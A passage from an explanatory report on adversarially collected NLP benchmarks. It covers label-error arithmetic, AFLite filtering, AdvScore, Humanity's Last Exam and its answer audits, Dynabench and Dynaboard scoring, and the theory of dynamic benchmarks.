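Together these make up 14% of all questions, and $0.045/0.14$, or about 32%, of them are mislabelled, so a perfect model would score only 68% on a test made from them. This assumes that when the label and the model are both wrong, their answers match. If they never matched, the share mislabelled would be 34%.

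With a label error rate $e$ and a true accuracy $a$, the mislabelled share is

$$\frac{ea}{ea+(1-e)(1-a)}$$

If $e$ stays at 5%, the share is 17% for a model with 80% accuracy, 50% for one with 95% and 84% for one with 99%. Writers' mistakes will therefore make up a larger share of a test collected against a stronger model, unless other people check the examples, as ANLI's verifiers did.

### Filtering test sets with eighteen models

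In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) looked for both effects in real data. Hiring people to write questions against many different models would be expensive, so they mostly used AFLite, the program that deletes examples that are easy for a chosen model. They changed it to train its simple classifiers only on training examples and then remove the predictable examples from a separate evaluation set.

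They repeated this with 18 pre-trained models as the adversary, from very small models related to RoBERTa to the largest versions of DeBERTa. They used SNLI, MultiNLI and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. Each time they filtered a dataset, they tested all 18 models on the remaining examples.

Filtering with a stronger adversary generally produced a harder test. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI evaluation set, but none exceeded 45% after filtering with the strongest DeBERTa. On three of the four datasets, however, the weakest models did slightly better as the adversary got stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest that filtering with a weak adversary keeps the examples that contradict simple shortcuts, which weak models get wrong, whereas a strong adversary answers those examples correctly, so they are removed.

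The models' ranking changed with the adversary, especially on SNLI and MultiNLI, but this isn't necessarily a sign of bias. After filtering with strong adversaries, all 18 models scored between about 35% and 45% on these two datasets, so neighbouring models were on average little more than half a point apart. A score of 40% on a test of 1,000 examples has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so chance alone could reorder many of the models. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, where scores stayed further above random guessing, stronger models still tended to rank higher.

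There is better evidence that these tests penalize the model used as the adversary. When Phang and colleagues filtered with a model and then tested the same model, it usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose. If the changes were only noise, some of the lower-ranked models would have moved up. The penalty also extends to separately trained copies of the adversary. The researchers trained the adversary on a small part of the training data and the tested model on nearly all of it, so the two shared only their pre-training. Retraining the adversary, as Bartolo and colleagues did, therefore removes only some of its disadvantage.

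The filtered tests also contained more disputed labels. Five people had labelled each evaluation example in SNLI and MultiNLI, and they agreed less on the examples that remained after filtering with stronger adversaries. Their agreement was high on the examples that AFLite removed in its first pass, whichever model it used. This fits the arithmetic, but low agreement doesn't prove that a label is wrong. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the remaining examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

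Their tests on human-written data were much smaller. They trained the models on ordinary NLI data or SQuAD and tested them on ANLI or the "Beat the AI" questions, respectively. About half of the models did no better than chance on ANLI's first round. Most also did no better than chance on the second and third rounds, though the largest DeBERTa models did. RoBERTa-large, which those two rounds were written to fool, scored well below chance. On "Beat the AI", questions collected with a stronger model in the loop were again harder for all the models tested.

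Apart from the adversary's own rank, the rankings were more stable than under filtering, and stronger models still did relatively well. But only two of the 18 models, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, were adversaries for these datasets. Neither was among the strongest adversaries in the filtering experiment, where the rankings changed most. The results therefore can't show whether people writing against a top model would distort rankings as much as filtering does.

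### Bowman and Dahl's objection

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that finding examples on which current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. They use the term "adversarial filtering" for both automatic filtering and data collection with people, and object to using either to build a standard test. Samuel Bowman also worked on the study by Phang and colleagues.

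They accept most of the complaints that led to adversarial collection, including that models topped existing benchmarks while still failing simple tests. Their main requirement is validity, meaning that if one system clearly beats another on a benchmark, that should be strong evidence that it is better at the task. They give two reasons why adversarial tests don't meet this requirement.

Adversarially collected tests create an incentive to build models that differ from the adversary, even if they are no better. A developer can top the leaderboard with a model that makes fewer errors than the adversary, or just different ones, as D does in the table above. Bowman and Dahl imagine researchers avoiding the text used to pre-train the adversary so that their own model makes different mistakes.

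Adversarial collection also reduces a test's coverage. A test made from a model's failures concentrates on a few kinds of difficulty and leaves out whatever the model already does well, even if the task requires it. For example, if the model handles negation reliably, few examples that depend on negation will remain, and a later model that is bad at negation will lose few points.

Bowman and Dahl also ask for reliable labels. An example can have two defensible labels even when annotators are careful. Most Americans would deny that "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich", but some pedants and regulators would disagree. Bowman and Dahl cite an estimate that 20% of the examples in several inference datasets are significantly ambiguous. Adversarial selection would probably favour such examples, and Phang and colleagues' agreement figures suggest that it does.

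Bowman and Dahl also require statistical power, which favours hard tests. An improvement from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of errors as one from 80% to 81%, but it takes far more examples to detect. They put the difference at two orders of magnitude, while the usual approximation, in which the necessary sample grows with $p(1-p)/\Delta^2$ for accuracy $p$ and difference $\Delta$, gives a factor of about twelve. They estimate that labelling 500,000 examples ten times each would cost more than $1 million at $15 an hour. A hard test can be smaller, provided that its difficulty doesn't come from bad labels.

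Bowman and Dahl prefer to start with ordinary crowdsourced data and have experts fill the gaps, as in contrast sets. They also mention a Chinese NLI dataset whose writers earned bonuses for avoiding overused words. Neither method depends on a particular model's errors, though Bowman and Dahl admit that it will be hard to show convincingly that such tests are valid.

### Ensembles, checks and new rounds

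People who collect data adversarially have several ways to answer these objections. Some were already part of ANLI's design.

If a test uses both A and B as adversaries and contains every question that either gets wrong, it has 300 questions. Each model answers 100 of them correctly and scores 33%, so the test no longer favours one over the other, but it still favours models that were not used as adversaries. Suppose a third model also answers 800 of the original 1,000 questions correctly, and shares 100 errors with A and 100 with B, including 50 that all three share. It fails 150 of the 300 questions and scores 50%. Phang and colleagues think that combining varied adversaries may reduce the penalty and make rankings more stable. But it would cost more, and the filter would still favour examples with disputed labels, as it did with every adversary they tried.

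ANLI's later rounds used several RoBERTa models, but these shared their pre-training, so using more than one did little to keep the test from concentrating on errors that all RoBERTa models make.

Having other people check the questions deals directly with wrong labels. If checkers caught 90% of the mislabelled questions in the earlier example and kept all the good ones, the mislabelled share would fall from 32% to $0.0045/0.0995$, or 4.5%. However, the checkers must be able to answer the questions, and they will miss any error they share with the writer. Checking also does not remove the effect of the choice of adversary, because a correctly labelled question can still be one that happens to be hard for A.

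Dynabench, a platform for continuous adversarial data collection, was built around repeated rounds. Collecting against an updated model changes which model is at a disadvantage, and a test that combines many rounds depends less on any one adversary. Each round still leaves out the kinds of examples its own adversary handles well. Keeping ordinary examples in the test would restore that coverage but make the test easier.

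A collection of RoBERTa's errors is the right evidence for finding out what RoBERTa gets wrong, once someone has checked the labels. It becomes a problem when researchers also use it to decide whether RoBERTa is better than another model. Researchers who use the collection only for diagnosis therefore avoid most of Bowman and Dahl's objection, but they can no longer claim that the data is a better benchmark.

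Bowman and Dahl themselves suggest an adversarial competition in which people would attack each system separately and the organisers would measure how hard it was to find valid failures. No system would face questions selected for another system's errors. They would hold such competitions occasionally, alongside frequent tests on an ordinary benchmark. The randomised trial in which crowdworkers attacked four versions of RoBERTa compared models in this way.

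### AdvScore

A question can stump a model because it exposes a weakness, or because it is obscure or badly written. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (Sung, Gor and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure called AdvScore to separate these cases. The score is high when skilled people answer a question correctly and skilled models don't.

The calculation starts with answers from both people and models. It estimates a skill $s_i$ for each of them, and a difficulty $d_j$ and a discrimination $\gamma_j$ for each question. Discrimination measures how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with skill:

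$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma_j(s_i-d_j)}}$$

This is the formula Kordi and colleagues used to estimate difficulty, with discrimination added. AdvScore then combines three quantities.

1. The margin $\mu_j$ is the difference between two probabilities of a correct answer. One is for a typical skilled person, whose skill is the average among people who are above average. The other is for a typical skilled model, defined in the same way.
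2. The disagreement $\delta_j$ is how much the probability of a correct answer varies among the most skilled people, usually those at least one standard deviation above the mean.
3. The bonus $\kappa_j$ rewards questions that separate high skill from low. It is $1-e^{-I_j}$, where $I_j=\int \gamma_j^2\,p(1-p)\,ds$ is the total information the question gives about skill. For positive $\gamma_j$ the integral equals $\gamma_j$, so the bonus is simply $1-e^{-\gamma_j}$.

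The score for a question is

$$\text{AdvScore}_j = \frac{\mu_j}{1+\delta_j}\,(1+\kappa_j)$$

and a dataset's score is the average over its questions.

For example, suppose the typical skilled person has a skill of 1, the typical skilled model has a skill of 0, and a question has a difficulty of 0.5 and a discrimination of 2. The person has a 73% chance of answering correctly and the model has a 27% chance, so the margin is 0.46. With a bonus of 0.86 and a disagreement of 0.05, the question scores about 0.82. If the discrimination were only 0.2, the chances would be 52.5% and 47.5%, and the question would score at most 0.06.

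The disagreement term is meant to penalise ambiguous questions, but as written it may miss them. Sung and colleagues give the example "What is a capital of Georgia?", which could mean Atlanta or Tbilisi. They expect its discrimination to be close to zero, so that everyone has about an even chance whatever their skill. The experts' predicted probabilities would then hardly differ, so $\delta_j$ would also be close to zero. The question would still get a low score, but this would come from its small margin rather than the penalty. Consistent with this, disagreement is highest in the two datasets with the highest discrimination.

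| Dataset | Margin | Discrimination bonus | Disagreement | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA (trivia, written for this study) | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| Wallace and colleagues' Quizbowl questions | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| FM2 (claims to check against Wikipedia) | −0.05 | 0.22 | 0.01 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle (two-step factual questions) | −0.12 | 0.93 | 0.11 | −0.21 |

A negative score means that skilled models did better than skilled people. Sung and colleagues also traced each score from 2020 to 2024 by adding models in order of release. The Quizbowl questions had the highest score in 2020, but it then fell sharply. The scores for FM2 and Bamboogle were negative from 2022 onward. AdvQA's score fell least.

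AdvQA's 182 questions came from a competition in which trivia writers tried to stump older models such as DistilBERT and T5. To answer one question, you have to name the play left after subtracting four from a group that includes Barnard and Smith. Both belong to the Seven Sisters colleges, so the answer is Chekhov's *Three Sisters*. AdvQA's score also reflects answers from models the writers had not seen, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, so the score can't result only from testing models on their own errors.

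Comparisons between the datasets are less reliable because different people answered each one. Both crowdworkers and teams of trivia experts answered AdvQA, while only crowdworkers answered Bamboogle, and one of them responded "No idea" when asked who directed the highest-grossing film. Bamboogle's margin might have been positive if more skilled people had answered it. AdvScore is also expensive to use because it requires so many human answers.

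The newest models in that study date from 2024. *Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (November 2026), is a more recent test with a similar aim. Its 544 prompts are supposed to be easy enough for people that a leading model's failure would be surprising. One task is to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt.

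The prompts come in families of four, and Kelly and colleagues emphasise a stricter score that requires consistent success within a family. The same five models averaged 85.8% on it. If consistent success means answering all four prompts correctly, a model with 97% accuracy and independent errors would score $0.97^4$, or 88.5%, so most of the drop follows from the stricter rule. Still, the best models of late 2026 failed some easy prompts, and 73% of the wrong answers in the study were on visual perception.

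### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the best-known recent test screened against models, instead consists of questions that hardly anyone can answer. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed its 2,500 questions, which cover more than a hundred subjects. One question is how many paired tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird supports. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI organised the project and offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

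Contributors first had to try their questions on leading models of the time.

1. For a question with an image, the models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Text-only questions also went to o1-mini and o1-preview.
2. A question with a short exact answer had to defeat all of them. A multiple-choice question could be answered correctly by one, in case of a lucky guess.
3. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.
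4. Reviewers with graduate degrees commented on these questions, and the organisers and expert reviewers made the final choice. According to Scale AI, 3,000 questions were in the first public release. Later corrections and removals left 2,500.

The exam therefore used several adversaries from three companies, which should limit the disadvantage to any one of them. The first results, from early 2025, are consistent with this.

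| Model | Used in screening | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7 | 89 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1 | 84 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6 | 88 |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0 | 83 |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.0 | 87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6 | 82 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text-only questions) | No | 8.5 | 73 |
| o3-mini (text-only questions) | No | 13.4 | 80 |

Grok 2 was not used for screening, but it scored lower than three of the four screening models in the table. The higher scores of R1 and o3-mini may reflect greater ability, less overlap with the screening models' errors, or both. The screening models scored above zero mainly because their answers vary between attempts. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are partly by design and that small gains near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

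They are less cautious about calibration. Calibration error measures the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, and they take the high values as a sign that models fail to recognise the limits of their knowledge. Some of this error must come from the screening, which removed questions that the models had answered correctly and with good reason to be confident. We can't tell from the figures how overconfident the models were on difficult questions in general.

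Wrong answers in the key were a bigger problem. Reviewers did not have to verify a contributor's full solution if that would take more than five minutes. FutureHouse, a nonprofit that develops AI for scientific research, later audited the chemistry and biology questions. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that FutureHouse used a literature-searching program and human experts to check 321 text-only questions. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* adds that FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of questions in response.

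Phan and colleagues got lower figures from their own checks. Experts disagreed with the official answer for an estimated 15.4% of the public questions, after the original authors had a chance to reply. In a sample from biology, chemistry and health, the figure was about 18%. It rose to 25% if a single dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, which Phan and colleagues consider close to FutureHouse's method. In some cases, only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter. The two audits' results therefore differ partly because they counted disagreement differently, but both found a substantial number of doubtful answers.

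Very few careless submissions would be enough to cause this. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong official answer, that would be 2,100 questions. Nearly all of them would have defeated the models, since a model that knew the truth would not match the key. They would then have made up about 16% of the 13,000 questions that passed the screening. (The real calculation is more complicated, because one question may account for several attempts and the reviewers removed some of the bad ones.)

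Doubtful answers mattered little while models failed more than 85% of the questions, but they matter more as scores rise. If 15% of the official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 85%, and it could score higher only by reproducing the contributors' mistakes. Phan and colleagues thought in 2025 that models might pass 50% by the end of that year, and announced a version of the exam that they would keep correcting and extending.

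The scores in the table are now historical. On October 27, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a major model-testing company, replaced the exam in its main index with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Half of these test reasoning and half test knowledge, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which now lists the original exam as a legacy test. HLE-Diamond makes up a tenth of the index, so a model's overall index score does not show how well it does on the exam.

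## Platforms for tests that are continually renewed

Even Humanity's Last Exam lasted less than two years in Artificial Analysis's main index. Organisers of dynamic benchmarks try to plan for this by replacing or adding to the items as models improve.

Tests can be renewed in three main ways. People can write new items against the best current model, as in adversarial data collection. Organisers can draw items from recent events, such as news that appeared after a model's training data ends, so that the model cannot have memorised the answers. Users can also compare models continuously. Each user sends a request to two models and picks the better answer, and the organisers turn many such votes into a ranking. Only the first method is adversarial, because the other two include items whether or not a model gets them wrong.

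### Dynabench

Facebook's AI laboratory, now Meta AI, launched Dynabench, the best-known adversarial platform, in September 2020. According to Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020), machines took about 18 years to reach human level on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but only about a year to beat people on GLUE, a collection of language tasks. Dynabench's organisers planned to start a new round whenever new models could handle most of the examples that had fooled the old ones, a process that Meta AI said "cannot saturate".

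Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) give the full argument in *Dynabench*. They wanted to measure how often a model fails when people are trying to make it fail, because they considered worst-case behaviour more important than average behaviour for systems in critical uses. They also wanted to train better models on the resulting examples and then have people try to fool those models. ANLI, which collected its data in three rounds, was the forerunner.

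A restaurant review shows how an example passes through the platform.

1. The writer enters a positive review, which calls the tacos "to die for" and adds that "it stinks" not to be able to come back soon.
2. The model replies almost at once with a probability for each label. Suppose it chooses "negative".
3. The writer can explain why the review is positive and what may have misled the model. A tool shows which words influenced the model most.
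4. Other people check the label.
5. The example goes into the dataset for that round, which the organisers release for testing and training.

The main measure is the validated model error rate, a fooling rate that counts only errors other people have confirmed. Kiela and colleagues reported it for the first four tasks.

| Task | Rounds by early 2021 | Examples | Validated error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
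| Natural language inference | 4 | 170,294 | 33.24 |
| Question answering | 2 | 36,406 | 33.74 |
| Sentiment (positive, negative or neutral) | 3 | 19,975 | 35.00 |
| Hate speech | 4 | 41,255 | 43.90 |

The first two rates probably come from far fewer examples than the table lists. ANLI accounts for 169,265 of the inference examples and "Beat the AI" for 36,000 of the questions, which leaves 1,029 and 406 for the new rounds. The published rates correspond to whole numbers of errors in the new rounds (342 and 137). The rates also can't apply to the full ANLI data, since verifiers confirmed only 8% to 18% of attempts in its three rounds.

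Kiela and colleagues conclude from the table that language processing was "far from solved". The table does show that people could still fool the models of 2021 quite often when they tried. But the rise in the rate at which writers fooled the model, from 8.6% in ANLI's round 3 to 33% in round 4, is weak evidence about the models themselves, because the set-up had changed and the writers may have changed too. Kiela and colleagues wanted more expert linguists to take part, and expected them to fool models much more often than crowdworkers do.

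The organisers also tried to fix known problems in the new rounds. For inference, they put two models with different architectures in the loop, instead of several copies of RoBERTa. In the sentiment task, some workers edited a sentence from a real review and others wrote one from scratch. The edited sentences were more varied.

### Objections to a moving test

Kiela and colleagues list several objections to their own proposal. One is that people trying to fool a model write unnatural text. They accept this and recommend combining adversarial examples with ordinary ones for both training and testing.

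Another concern is that progress could be cyclical, because writers might concentrate on the latest model's weaknesses while the model loses what it learned in earlier rounds. Kiela and colleagues would therefore test each model on every round and on good static tests, perhaps giving older rounds less weight. They expect writers to correct any remaining bias "in the limit", because writers can again exploit any weakness that returns.

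They have less to say about the objection that a test cannot account for models that don't exist yet. They call this criticism "very valid" and can only assume that a varied group of good models is a reasonable stand-in for future ones.

Deciding whether a generated summary or translation is wrong is much harder than checking whether a model chose the wrong label. Researchers have suggested asking the person who wrote the input whether the output is good enough, but they say the question needs more research.

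Adversarial examples are also expensive. Writing and checking an example cost about $0.50 for SNLI, $0.64 for MultiNLI and $1.00 for ANLI, and Kiela and colleagues expected the price to rise as models became harder to fool. They accepted the expense in the hope that each example would be worth more and that the tests would last longer. ANLI has lasted well, since it still separated the models that researchers tested on it in November 2026.

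Perhaps the biggest obstacle was that results from different rounds are not comparable. Kiela and colleagues replied that researchers already accept this in machine translation, where a competition uses a new test each year. A few months later, the Dynabench team offered a better answer.

### Dynaboard's combined score

With *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021), researchers uploaded their models instead of their scores. The platform could then test old models on every new round of test data and run all competing models on the same virtual hardware.

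This also let the platform measure more than accuracy. It recorded how many examples a model processed per second and how much memory it used. To test fairness, it changed gendered words or replaced names such as "James" with "Jamal", and measured how often the model's answer stayed the same. To test robustness, it introduced typing errors and small paraphrases and made the same measurement.

To combine these measures into one "Dynascore", Ma and colleagues borrowed the idea of an exchange rate from economics. They sort the models by performance and see how much of another measure $M$, such as memory saved, changes between each model $x_i$ and the next. The average rate for $n$ models is

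$$\text{AMRS}(M) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\left|\frac{M(x_i)-M(x_{i+1})}{\text{perf}(x_i)-\text{perf}(x_{i+1})}\right|$$

AMRS stands for "average marginal rate of substitution". Dividing by it converts each measure into points of performance, and the Dynascore is a weighted sum:

$$\text{Dynascore}(x) = \sum_M w_M\,\frac{M(x)}{\text{AMRS}(M)}$$

Performance has a rate of 1 and, by default, half the total weight. The other measures share the rest equally.

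In a made-up example with three models and two measures, going from model A to model B saves 2 GB but loses 4 points of accuracy, or 0.5 GB per point. Going from B to C saves 1.5 GB and loses 1 point, or 1.5 GB per point. The average is 1 GB per point, so each gigabyte saved counts as one point of accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Memory saved (GB) | Score with equal weights | Score with 75% of the weight on memory |
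|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 8.0 | 44.0 | 26.0 |
| B | 76 | 10.0 | 43.0 | 26.5 |
| C | 75 | 11.5 | 43.3 | 27.4 |

With equal weights A comes first, but someone who needs a small model can change the weights and get C.

The exchange rate is fragile because two models with nearly the same performance can dominate the average. In Ma and colleagues' question-answering results, DeBERTa and ELECTRA differed by 0.18 points in F1 but by about 18 GB in memory. The average rate, calculated from the published table, is about 16 GB per point with this pair and 1.3 GB without it. Memory therefore had almost no effect on the default ranking. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are sensitive to how they treat small differences in performance, and describe the default rates as a starting point for users to adjust.

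DeBERTa ranked first on all four tasks, but the lower rankings were sometimes odd. In the sentiment task, a program that always gave the same label got an overall score of 57.9, slightly above fastText's 57.4, although fastText performed 17 points better. Because the program's answer never changed, it got perfect marks for fairness and robustness, which raised its overall score.

### Opening the platform to other researchers

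Adding a task to Dynabench at first took months of programming. *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) reduced this to writing a short configuration file that specifies what people enter, what the model returns and how to score it. The software then builds the web pages and the leaderboard. Anyone could propose a task, but an administrator had to approve it. Task owners had to find and pay their own workers, and could host models on their own servers so that no single organisation had to pay for everything.

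By April 2022 Dynabench had 24 tasks, 5,595 crowdworkers and 559,229 examples. The new tasks included questions about images and hate speech written with emoji. The platform had hosted only 38 rounds of data collection, about 1.6 per task. If that total includes the 13 rounds of the first four tasks, the other 20 tasks had 25 rounds between them, so few can have gone through the repeated cycle that Dynabench was built for. Some task owners wanted only the leaderboard. For instance, the organisers of a translation competition covering more than 10,000 language pairs had not collected any data on the platform.

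### A theory of dynamic benchmarks

*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) studies mathematically whether many more rounds would help. In its model, $D$ is the distribution of all the examples that matter, and the benchmark starts from ordinary data $D_0$. Each round $t$ has three steps.

1. Developers train a model $h_t$ on the current data $D_t$. Its error rate on that data is at most $\epsilon$.
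2. Annotators find all the examples in $D$ that $h_t$ gets wrong. Call this set of errors $\bar{D}_t$.
3. The organisers make the next dataset, $D_{t+1}$, by mixing $D_0$ and all the error sets so far, usually in equal parts.

The final answer to any question is a majority vote of all the models. Shirali and colleagues assume at first that some model in the family could label everything correctly.

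If training were perfect ($\epsilon = 0$), three models would be enough. Each would be right on every example the earlier ones got wrong, so no two would be wrong on the same example and the majority would always be right.

With imperfect training, three models still help a lot. Suppose that $D_0$ is the same as $D$ and that $\epsilon$ is 1%.

- The first model gets at most 1% of $D$ wrong.
- Half of the second model's training data consists of the first model's errors. Since its overall error is at most 1%, it gets at most 2% of either half wrong. The two models therefore share errors on at most 2% of 1%, or 0.02% of $D$.
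- The third model's data has three equal parts, and it gets at most 3% of any part wrong. It shares errors with the first model on at most 0.03% of $D$, and with the second on at most 0.06%.

The majority vote is wrong only where at least two models are wrong, which is at most 0.11% of $D$. The general bound is $11\epsilon^2$, and Shirali and colleagues prove that the error is of order $\epsilon^2$ whenever $D_0$ is close enough to $D$.

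After that, the guarantee stops improving. Each new round makes every older part a smaller share of the data. With 100 equal parts, a model could get every example from one earlier round wrong and still have an error rate of only 1%. Shirali and colleagues prove that for any number of rounds there are cases in which the vote's error stays at or above $\epsilon^2/8$, however the organisers weight the data and the votes. Adding more rounds therefore doesn't guarantee that writers will eventually correct every bias.

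This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't mean that every benchmark stalls after three rounds. The gap between $11\epsilon^2$ and $\epsilon^2/8$ is also wide, and later rounds might still bring improvement within it.

Wrong or arbitrary labels make things worse because they are more common among a model's errors than in the data as a whole. Shirali and colleagues prove that if more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of examples have random labels, those examples can come to make up a substantial part of the benchmark over many rounds.

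A more complex design reduces the error further. The organisers run three rounds and treat the majority vote of the resulting models as a single model. Annotators look for that combined model's errors, which the organisers add to the starting data for another three rounds. The organisers repeat this step once more, and a final vote combines the three results. The error falls to order $\epsilon^3$, not the $\epsilon^4$ one might expect from squaring the error twice. By Shirali and colleagues' count, this takes nine rounds of annotation. The three groups of rounds cannot run in parallel, because annotators might then find the same weaknesses.

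Shirali and colleagues also ran simulations without people, using SNLI and CIFAR-10, a set of small images. They kept only examples that a first model had labelled correctly, so that a perfect score was possible, and had a program give more weight to each new model's errors. The error of the majority vote levelled off above zero on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, runs that started badly tended to stay bad. These results show that progress can stall outside a specially constructed example, but because the models were small, they do not show that it would stall with a large pre-trained model.

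### How real collection differs from the theory

The theory assumes that annotators find every error, in the right proportions, but real annotators find a few kinds of error and reuse them, as Romero Diaz and colleagues did when they learned to ask for "full" answers. Shirali and colleagues point out that their generous assumptions strengthen their negative results, since even ideal annotators cannot guarantee progress. But the same assumptions weaken the positive results, which may not hold for real annotators.

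The assumption about training is even further from practice. In the theory, with $\epsilon$ at 5%, a model trained on equal parts of ordinary data and earlier errors would get at most 10% of those errors wrong. After training on ANLI's first two rounds, RoBERTa still got 56% of the round 2 test wrong. Confirmed errors made up a much smaller share of ANLI's training data than the theory requires, but new adversarial examples were still much harder to learn than the theory assumes.

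The guarantee is also useless at error rates above about 9%, where $11\epsilon^2$ is larger than $\epsilon$. The best model in the twenty-round experiment on ten passages had an error rate of almost 16%, so the continued improvement after round 3 doesn't conflict with the theory.

Shirali and colleagues seem to overstate their results when they present them as a causal explanation of the bottlenecks in earlier experiments. They identify one way a benchmark can stall, but forgetting old rounds was not the obvious problem in ANLI, where RoBERTa's score on round 1 rose as it trained on later rounds. Label noise fits better, since verifiers rejected or disagreed on half of the apparent successes in ANLI's later rounds. The theory also keeps $\epsilon$ fixed, whereas much of the later progress on ANLI came from larger models with better pre-training.

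### The 2022 workshop and the move to MLCommons

Researchers from the Dynabench project helped organise a workshop on dynamic adversarial data collection in Seattle in July 2022. The proceedings, ACL's *The First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection (DADC)* (2022), list eight papers, including Phang and colleagues' study of unfairness to the model in the loop.

Samuel Bowman's keynote "Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks" returned to the objections Bowman had raised with Dahl. Bowman accepted adversarial collection as a source of training data, but considered it "essentially impossible" to build a usable static benchmark that way. Dynabench's founders never wanted a static benchmark, but in practice each round became one when it was released, as each ANLI round had.

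The workshop also held a contest on Dynabench, and Romero Diaz and colleagues had written their 100 questions for its first track. According to DADC Workshop's *The DADC Shared Task* (2022), the team with the highest validated error rate won that track. In another track, each team supplied 10,000 training examples, and the organisers trained five ELECTRA models on each set and tested them on the questions from the first track. The organisers hoped to cover other tasks in later years, but the ACL Anthology, the field's archive of papers, lists only the 2022 edition under *Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection (DADC)*.

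Facebook handed Dynabench to MLCommons, an industry consortium best known for its tests of AI hardware. When MLCommons announced a working group for the platform, it reported more than 1,800 registered users and over 500,000 examples. It planned to use the platform for DataPerf, a set of contests to build better datasets, with or without an adversary. MLCommons later merged the Dynabench and DataPerf groups.

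In late 2024, the merged group still planned to add three tasks a year to Dynabench and improve it for experiments with large language models, according to MLCommons' *Data-centric ML Research Working Group*. Its goals also included finding a "sustainable funding model" and deciding how to manage the platform as a product, so neither problem had been solved four years after the launch. The group still had a co-chair in June 2025, according to Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives web pages. That doesn't show how many people were still using Dynabench, and there is little public evidence of its activity in 2026.

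Neither Meta nor MLCommons appears to have announced or explained any decline of the platform. The best-documented difficulty is funding. Meta promised to pay annotators for the first four tasks, but owners of later tasks had to pay their own, and Kiela and colleagues had warned that costs would rise with each round. Two of the leading developers, Tristan Thrush and Douwe Kiela, had also left Meta by April 2022.

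The change in what models do probably mattered too, though this is an inference. Dynabench worked best for tasks with a label or a short answer to check. From late 2022, most attention went to chatbots that write free text, for which Kiela and colleagues had no ready solution. People still write attacks against current models in repeated rounds, but the best-documented efforts of 2025 and 2026 test safeguards against dangerous requests, and companies and governments run them for their own purposes.
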